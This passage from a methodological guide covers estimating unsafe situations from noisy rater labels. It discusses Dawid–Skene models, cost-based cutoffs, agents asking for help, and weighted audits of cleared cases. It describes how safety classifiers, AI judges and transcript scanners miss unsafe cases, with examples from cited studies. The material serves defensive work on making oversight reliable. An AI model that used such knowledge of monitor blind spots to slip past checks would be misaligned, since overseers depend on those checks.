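With the perfect expert and the fully trained agent, the Dawid–Skene model classified fewer than half of the situations correctly because it split them into the wrong two groups. On the left of the screen, where all the fruit is good, the expert and the agent always chose the same action. On the right, they sometimes chose different actions even in safe situations. The model separated situations with no mismatches from all the others, which fit the labels better than separating safe from unsafe.

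An expert that varies its actions produces mismatches on both sides of the screen. Safe situations then have similar labels wherever they occur, and unsafe ones stand out because they have more mismatches. With few labels, the variation made the model less accurate because the mismatch rates for safe and unsafe situations were hard to tell apart, but with many labels accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

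The agent that learned from varied demonstrations nevertheless scored far fewer points, because the model's estimate of the prevalence of unsafe situations was now too low. With the cutoff chosen from that estimate, the agent rarely asked for help. Its classifier still ranked situations very well. It scored a random unsafe situation above a random safe one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the classifier trained on perfect demonstrations. When the researchers supplied the true prevalence, the agent that learned from varied demonstrations earned much more than the one that learned from perfect demonstrations.

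Since nobody knows the true prevalence in practice, another experiment used a third of the labels on perfect demonstrations, to estimate the prevalence, and the rest on varied ones. This worked much better than varied demonstrations alone, but the perfect demonstrations helped by making the estimate too high. Choosing the cutoff by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms would be a sounder way to make the agent cautious than relying on an error that happened to help.

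The paper reports that relaxing both assumptions together improved performance over relaxing either one. This holds for the Dawid–Skene model's accuracy but not for its reward, which was 17.7, well below the 53.9 for the partly trained agent with a perfect expert. The higher reward also needs careful interpretation, because a partly trained agent sometimes fails to move towards a bad fruit and so loses fewer points when it doesn't ask.

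### A helper with its own blind spots

In all these experiments, the agent could rely on whoever answered its questions. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, drop that assumption. In their driving game, the agent has never encountered an ambulance, and the helper, again a program simulating a person, drives badly near trucks. The two must decide which of them drives in each situation.

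When the agent and the helper disagree, either could be at fault. The method first identifies features that predict the helper's actions in demonstrations but that the agent learned to ignore. If the two disagree while such a feature is present, for example when an ambulance is nearby, the method counts the label as an error by the agent, and otherwise as an error by the helper. In the simulator, where the agent is well trained, the method attributes the disagreement to the helper if the helper's predicted action would be much worse than the agent's.

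In the experiments, a separate classifier learned to predict each driver's blind spots, and control went to the driver with the lower predicted risk. This method scored almost as well as the best possible handover policy. When the helper also made random errors, the method scored better than that policy, which was computed for a helper who made no random errors.

Choosing the right features was essential. The trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else, and a version of the method that used every feature treated red trees as a sign of danger, so it always handed control to the helper.

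The method assumes that the agent and the helper never share a blind spot. If both would drive past the same hazard, there is no mismatch and so no label to learn from. The car must also perceive something related to the ambulance, which makes this problem easier than the original example.

### Aggregating first or training on separate labels

A team can train a classifier without aggregating the labels first. Each label becomes a separate example, so a situation with three "unacceptable" labels and seven "acceptable" ones appears ten times. This approach did badly in Catcher.

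A classifier trained this way learns how often raters object to a situation, not how likely the situation is to be unsafe. With the rates in the 1,000-situation example, a perfect classifier would score every unsafe situation 0.3 and every safe one 0.02. A cutoff of 0.5 would flag nothing, while a cutoff of 0.1 would separate the two classes completely. Keeping each rater's label separate also preserves more evidence than taking a majority vote. The classifier would learn from about 150 "unacceptable" labels on unsafe situations, mixed with about 190 false alarms, whereas the vote would leave it two or three unsafe examples.

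In theory, training on separate labels works better than training on majority votes when the classifier's model of the raters is right. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse items with m labels each. The variance of the learned boundary between the classes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m with separate labels, but only to 1/√m with majority votes. Going from one label per item to 16 would therefore reduce the variance to about a sixteenth with separate labels and a quarter with majority votes. Training on votes also makes the classifier overconfident, because it learns how predictable the majority is and not how often individual raters object.

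If the model of the raters is wrong, voting eventually does better than keeping the labels separate, because the variance with separate labels stops falling as labels are added, while the variance with votes continues to fall slowly. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider voting more robust. But they assume that every rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every item, and with a hit rate of 0.3, that assumption is false for the unsafe situations a safety team wants to find.

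*To Aggregate or Not?*, by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023), compares aggregating labels with keeping them separate when a given share of the labels are wrong. Their theory favours separate labels when errors are common or each item has few labels. Their experiments on photographs labelled by people only partly fit this. With many labels per photograph and few errors, aggregation was reliably better, by about one percentage point or slightly more. With three labels per photograph and 18 per cent errors, separate labels beat voting by 0.25 points under standard training. The researchers treat that as a real difference, but their test across three training methods gives a p-value of 0.71, so chance could easily explain it.

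The two-class experiments used simulated raters who were equally accurate on both classes. Voting usually beat separate labels on one of these datasets, German, while aggregation by EM never did. These results are weak evidence about cautious safety raters, because estimating a separate error rate for each class has no advantage when the rates are the same.

#### Correcting for rater errors during training

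A third option combines the two approaches. The classifier predicts the probability p that a situation is unsafe, and the training program converts this into the probability that a rater will object:

P("unacceptable") = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

It then compares that figure with the labels. With the example's rates, a classifier that is certain a situation is dangerous predicts objections only 30 per cent of the time, so seven "acceptable" labels out of ten match its prediction. This method is called forward correction. The program can estimate the error rates at the same time, using what it learns about the situations to improve its estimates of the raters.

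Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, tested several methods of this kind on six datasets of images, text and music, with ten training runs for each. The best, AnnotMix, had a higher F1 score than a classifier trained on majority votes, but its probabilities were less reliable. No method significantly improved both the F1 score and the reliability of the probabilities. An agent that asks for help above a certain probability needs both, so a team using forward correction should check the probabilities against known answers. The researchers did not tune the methods' settings, and tuning can change such rankings considerably.

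#### When the raters disagree about what is harmful

None of these approaches settles a disagreement over values. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three versions of the language model BERT on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The first version learned from majority votes, and the second from the share of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these outputs.

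| Training labels | Accuracy, raters agreed | Accuracy, raters disagreed | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Share of raters | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate raters | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Keeping each rater's labels separate lowered the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers but did not improve its accuracy. Accuracy here presumably means agreement with the majority, since the only labels are the raters' own. If two of three raters agreed on a post, a classifier that gave the third rater's label would be counted as wrong. The lower confidence is therefore the more useful result, because a moderation system could send low-confidence posts to a person.

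*Bielik Guard* (2026) describes safety classifiers for Polish text that are trained on the percentage of raters who chose each category of harm. In testing, a text counts as belonging to a category if at least 60 per cent of raters chose that category. This suits a project that defines harm by how many people object, but it would be a poor way to find dangers that most raters overlook. If each text had ten labels and raters had a hit rate of 0.3, the 60 per cent rule would count about 95 per cent of the dangerous texts as safe, and a classifier that missed them would pass the test.

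## Set the cutoff and audit what was cleared

A cutoff turns each posterior probability into a decision to flag a situation or clear it. A cutoff of one half is right only if clearing an unsafe situation is exactly as bad as flagging a safe one, but clearing it is worse when, for example, it involves an ambulance. Some unsafe situations will be cleared whatever the cutoff, so someone has to check a sample of the cleared situations to estimate how many are unsafe.

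### From costs to a cutoff

Suppose a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, and count the cost of a false alarm as 1. If a situation has a probability q of being unsafe, clearing it has an expected cost of qR, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − q. Flagging is cheaper when qR is larger than 1 − q, which is the same as

q > 1/(1 + R)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general theory of decisions in which different errors have different costs. Only the ratio of the two costs matters here, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decision unchanged (SLDS LMU lecture slides).

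The cutoff is easy to miswrite as 1/R. A code example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, gives a cutoff of 1/5 when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, but the formula gives 1/6. The mistake is harmless when R is large, but when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it would put the cutoff at 1, and the team would never flag anything.

In the 1,000-situation example, an R of 10 gives a cutoff of 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. Situations with two "unacceptable" labels out of ten have a 44.5 per cent probability of being unsafe, and those with one have a 3.7 per cent probability, so the team should flag situations with two or more. An R of 50 lowers the cutoff to 2.0 per cent, so one "unacceptable" label is enough. The table gives the expected total loss under each rule, measured in false alarms.

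| "Unacceptable" labels needed | Misses | False alarms | Cost if R = 10 | Cost if R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more (majority vote) | 47.6 | 0 | 476 | 2,382 |
| 3 or more | 19.1 | 0.8 | 192 | 958 |
| 2 or more | 7.5 | 15.4 | 90 | 389 |
| 1 or more | 1.4 | 173.8 | 188 | 244 |

A team does not have to agree on an exact value of R. Requiring two "unacceptable" labels to flag a situation gives the lowest loss for any R between about 1.25 and 26, and requiring one gives the lowest loss between about 26 and 550. The team only has to decide whether it would accept 26 more false alarms to catch one more unsafe situation, which is the tradeoff of also flagging situations with just one "unacceptable" label.

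### Asking an expert

A team can also send a doubtful situation to an expert. Suppose this costs c, again measured in false alarms, and the expert is always right. Asking is then the cheapest of the three actions when

c/R < q < 1 − c

If an expert's opinion costs a fifth as much as a false alarm and R is 50, the team should ask the expert about any situation with a probability of being unsafe between 0.4 and 80 per cent. In the example, the team would clear the situations with no "unacceptable" labels, flag those with three or more, and ask about the 191 with one or two. The expected cost falls from 244 to about 110. The expert's opinions account for about 38 of that, and nearly all the rest comes from unsafe situations that no rater objected to.

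Experts also miss unsafe situations, which can make asking one worse than flagging the situation outright. Suppose the expert overlooks one unsafe situation in five, and the team clears whatever the expert passes. For a situation with two "unacceptable" labels, asking has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.445 × 0.2 × 50, or about 4.7, while flagging it outright has an expected loss of 0.56. For a situation with one such label, asking is still the best choice. An expert is therefore most useful for situations that are probably safe but not safe enough to clear. If a situation is quite likely to be unsafe and a miss would be very harmful, an expert's reassurance may not be enough to clear it.

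The same calculation applies to an agent that can stop and ask for help, as in the experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, with c as the burden of interrupting a person. The cutoff then depends on how bad each error is, instead of matching the estimated prevalence as theirs did.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20 per cent of the situations to which the model gives a 20 per cent probability of being unsafe are unsafe. Scikit-learn's example also requires calibrated probabilities for its cutoff, along with plentiful, representative data.

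A model with a false assumption can produce badly calibrated probabilities without warning. In the earlier case with 50 unsafe situations, half obvious and half subtle, the fitted Dawid–Skene model put the subtle ones in the safe class. It would give a situation with two "unacceptable" labels a 3 per cent probability of being unsafe, when the true probability is 14 per cent. With an R of 10, the team would clear these situations when it should flag them. For situations with one "unacceptable" label, the model would give 0.06 per cent, when the true probability is nearly 5 per cent.

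If raters make the same mistakes, a team would probably overestimate its recall too. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, notes that a latent-class model overestimates accuracy if it ignores positively correlated errors.

Experts can test calibration by judging a group of situations with similar posteriors. For the 26 situations with two "unacceptable" labels, the model's posteriors imply that 11 or 12 are unsafe, though chance could produce anything from about 7 to 16. If experts found only three, the team would know that its posteriors were too high. The test is much weaker for the 778 situations with no "unacceptable" labels. The predicted number of unsafe situations there is only one or two, so experts would have to check hundreds to tell whether the real number was five times as high.

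### How many cleared situations to check

With the cutoff at two labels, the team in the example clears 942 situations, about 7.5 of which are unsafe. If an expert checks 100 of them at random, the chance of finding no unsafe ones is roughly (1 − 7.5/942)¹⁰⁰, or 45 per cent, so a clean result from such a small audit is weak evidence that the cleared situations are all safe.

Checking the 164 situations with exactly one "unacceptable" label would find about six of the 7.5 misses, or one for every 27 checks, compared with one for every 126 if situations were checked at random. But these checks wouldn't measure how many misses are among the other 778 situations, so a team that also wants to know that needs to check a random sample of them.

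A simple rule covers audits that find no unsafe situations. If a share p of the cleared situations is unsafe, the chance that n checks all find nothing unsafe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the upper 95 per cent limit on the share. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. To support a claim that fewer than 0.5 per cent of cleared situations are unsafe, a team needs 600 clean checks. In the example the true share is 0.8 per cent, so an audit of that size would almost certainly find at least one unsafe situation, and the rule would not apply.

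The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of the pool. With only 942 cleared situations, about 425 clean checks would be enough to rule out five or more unsafe ones. The rule also assumes that the checker catches every unsafe situation. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allow for missed flaws when they plan audits of AI agents' transcripts. They calculate that, to rule out a flaw rate of 5 per cent, a perfect reviewer needs about 60 clean transcripts and one who recognises 80 per cent of flaws needs about 75. By the same reasoning, a checker who recognises 80 per cent of unsafe situations needs 750 clean checks instead of 600.

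A small share of the cleared situations can be a large share of the unsafe ones. Half a per cent of 942 is nearly five situations, or about a tenth of the 50 unsafe ones. If only ten situations in the whole set were unsafe, it would be almost half. It is therefore better to start from a target for recall. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on querying text with language models, does this for items that a system has discarded. If the team has confirmed G unsafe situations among those it flagged, a recall of at least t allows at most G(1 − t)/t misses. With 43 confirmed, a target of 80 per cent allows ten misses among the 942 cleared situations, and about 225 checks that find nothing unsafe would rule out 11 or more. A target of 90 per cent allows only four misses and requires about 425 such checks.

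An upper limit is useful for making claims but a poor input to the cost rule. After 100 clean checks, the limit is 3 per cent. A team with an R of 50 and a cutoff of 2 per cent might therefore decide to flag every cleared situation, even though the fitted model's estimate for them is only 0.8 per cent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper limits meant to be conservative can backfire in this way, and recommend using the full posterior distribution instead.

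### Weighting the audit to estimate recall

An efficient audit checks suspicious situations more heavily than others, so the raw results are not representative. Each checked situation has to count for all the situations it stands for. Its weight is the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group, and

recall = weighted unsafe situations that were flagged / all weighted unsafe situations

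Suppose experts check every flagged situation in the example, half of those with one "unacceptable" label and 200 of those with none.

| Group | Situations | Checked | Found unsafe | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 58 | 58 | 43 | 1 | 43 |
| Cleared, one "unacceptable" label | 164 | 82 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Cleared, none | 778 | 200 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 43/49, or 88 per cent. Without the weights it would be 43/46, or 93 per cent. The estimate is still quite uncertain after 340 checks. The sample is compatible with up to 13 unsafe situations in the group with one "unacceptable" label and up to 12 in the group with none, so a cautious 95 per cent interval for recall runs from 63 to 93 per cent. If checking the other 82 situations with one "unacceptable" label revealed three more unsafe ones, the lower end would rise to 70 per cent.

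Omitting the weights can greatly inflate estimated recall when the flagged group is small. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests an algorithm that looks for wrong labels in toxicity datasets. People rechecked 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They found 604 wrong labels, 415 of them among the flagged comments, and the paper reports a hit rate of 68.71 per cent (415 out of 604). But the algorithm had flagged only 4.82 per cent of the dataset, so each unflagged comment in the sample stands for about 20 times as many comments as each flagged one. With weights, the algorithm's estimated recall falls to about 10 per cent.

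Weighting can also lower an estimated error rate. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, rechecked 90 of 1,400 labels and found two wrong, or 2.2 per cent. The reviewers had oversampled the categories where errors seemed likely, and the rate after weighting to correct for this was 0.85 per cent.

Very large weights make an estimate sensitive to single errors. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which audits a model that reads police crash reports, avoided taking only 15 reports from one large group because each would have stood for more than 300 others, and one reader's mistake could have determined the result. The same risk applies to the situations that no rater objected to, which are numerous and nearly all safe. A second expert should confirm any unsafe situation found among them before the team applies a large weight to it.

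The width of the interval depends mainly on how many unsafe situations the audit finds, rather than how many checks it includes. Mohl and colleagues calculate that estimating a recall of 85 per cent to within 8.5 points takes about 100 confirmed cases. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 1,000 checks at a prevalence of 10 per cent and 10,000 at 1 per cent. They sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately to reduce the number of checks, but still confirmed fewer than 100 cases. Reviewers confirmed ten cases for one of their AI scanners, which looked for broken tools. The scanner had flagged nine of them, but its weighted recall was only 74 per cent, with an interval from 42 to 100.

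*TensorBound* (2026), a study of software failures, shows how wide the interval can be even after a large audit. Two people reviewed 600 records that an initial filter had excluded and found four relevant failures. That implies about 45 missed failures in total, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 14 to 111, and the filter's recall could be from 70 to 95 per cent.

### Comparing the label counts with the model

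The team can check the model's fit using labels it already has. The fitted model predicts how many situations should have zero, one, two or more "unacceptable" labels. If it predicts 26 situations with two such labels, chance could produce anything from about 16 to 36. An observed count of 50 would mean that the model was wrong, perhaps because some safe situations attract many more false alarms than others. Making the same comparison for each pair of raters can reveal mistakes that both raters make.

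The usual summary is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts. *Latent Class Analysis* warns against the standard significance test when some expected counts are below five, as they nearly always are when unsafe situations are rare. The alternative is to simulate many datasets from the fitted model and count how many fit at least as badly as the real one. In that article's data on 258 Ugandan children, the standard test rejected the simplest model, but 12.5 per cent of the simulated datasets fitted at least as badly, so the evidence against the model was weak.

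A poor fit is a reason to distrust the posteriors, but a model can fit well and still be wrong. The model that missed the subtle unsafe situations predicted every label count to within about one. Different models can also agree and be wrong. In some of the article's simulations, with 250 patients and a prevalence of 8 per cent, several models gave similar but badly wrong estimates, with errors of up to 0.4 in the hit rate. Adding the true status of 20 per cent of patients greatly reduced the errors. A team should therefore add its audit results to the model as known answers, and keep their sampling weights in any estimate of prevalence.

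### When the experts disagree

An audit can underestimate recall if it treats experts as infallible. Suppose experts recognise every unsafe situation but also object to 1 per cent of safe ones. If they checked all 942 cleared situations, they would report about nine safe situations as unsafe, along with the 7.5 that really are, and the estimated recall would fall from 85 to about 72 per cent. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* describes the same effect in medicine, where ignoring errors in the reference test can make a new test look worse than it is.

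Asking a second expert to confirm each reported problem removes most false ones, but it can't recover a danger that the first expert marked safe. Rechecking only the situations where the expert and the model disagree isn't enough either, since both may be wrong. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of medical methods, calls this discrepancy analysis and says it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Another expert also has to check some of the situations on which everyone agrees.

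The best-documented recent example is a clinical study, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). AI systems made decisions at successive stages of 300 patients' cases, and an AI judge rated each decision for potential harm. Clinically trained reviewers then checked 300 of the 1,289 resulting decision sequences. The researchers took at least two sequences, where available, from every group defined by the judge's ratings, including those the judge had cleared, and weighted the results.

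Three people rated each decision independently, without seeing the judge's rating or any later evidence. A senior physician settled the 23 per cent of decisions where the ratings were far apart or someone disputed a critical action, and the median rating stood for the rest. Senior physicians also reviewed a random 10 per cent of the decisions settled by the median, and 2.0 per cent of those verdicts changed. That is reassuring, but they checked only about 106 decisions, so the 2 per cent is probably about two changes.

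The AI judge had called 50 per cent of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 per cent for the clinicians in the audit. But when ten of the clinicians rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their chance-corrected agreement on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe was only 0.16. Chen and colleagues conclude that a safety rate is always relative to a stated standard. Unsafe decisions were common in their data, so a team looking for rare ones would have to put more of its checks into the cleared groups.

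Other safety datasets have much less documentation or involve an easier problem. People reviewed all 1,000 agent transcripts in *ATBench* (2026) and changed five verdicts, only one of them from safe to unsafe, but about half of the transcripts were unsafe. *Before You Continue* (2026), which tests whether chatbots notice urgent dangers, had one person check six replies that a rule had labelled "proceed", and one label was wrong. With only six checks, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

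Some cases will remain undecided, and a team shouldn't count them as safe by default. In a related audit of corrections to the AI's errors, Chen and colleagues never converted "cannot determine" into a safe answer. *AgentAuditor* (2025) keeps such cases in its dataset under the label "ambiguous". A team can calculate recall twice, first counting the undecided cases as safe and then as unsafe. If experts had been unable to decide about two more of the 82 situations in the example audit, recall would be 88 per cent with undecided cases counted as safe and 81 per cent (43/53) with them counted as unsafe.

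Experts also need to apply the definition the project set at the start. One bad matching case is enough to make a situation a blind spot, so experts auditing for blind spots have to review new encounters or consider which other real cases would look the same to the car.

### What to report

The team should fix the sample size and sampling groups before the audit starts. If it changes the cutoff because of what it finds, it needs a fresh sample to measure the new recall. A report should then give readers enough to repeat the calculation:

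- the definition of "unsafe", the instructions to raters and how each label was collected
- every raw label with an anonymous rater code, including labels that the team later corrected
- the model, its priors and constraints, and its estimates of prevalence, hit rate and false-alarm rate
- the observed and predicted label counts
- the cutoff, the value of R behind it and who chose that value
- the number of situations flagged, referred to an expert and cleared
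- the size of each audit group, how many situations experts checked in it and how many they found unsafe
- recall with its 95 per cent interval, and the same figure for a majority vote on the same situations
- the number of safe situations flagged, as well as the share of flags that were correct
- how often the experts disagreed, how the team settled it and how many cases stayed undecided
- the list of audited situations with each expert's verdict, which the public release of *TensorBound* leaves out
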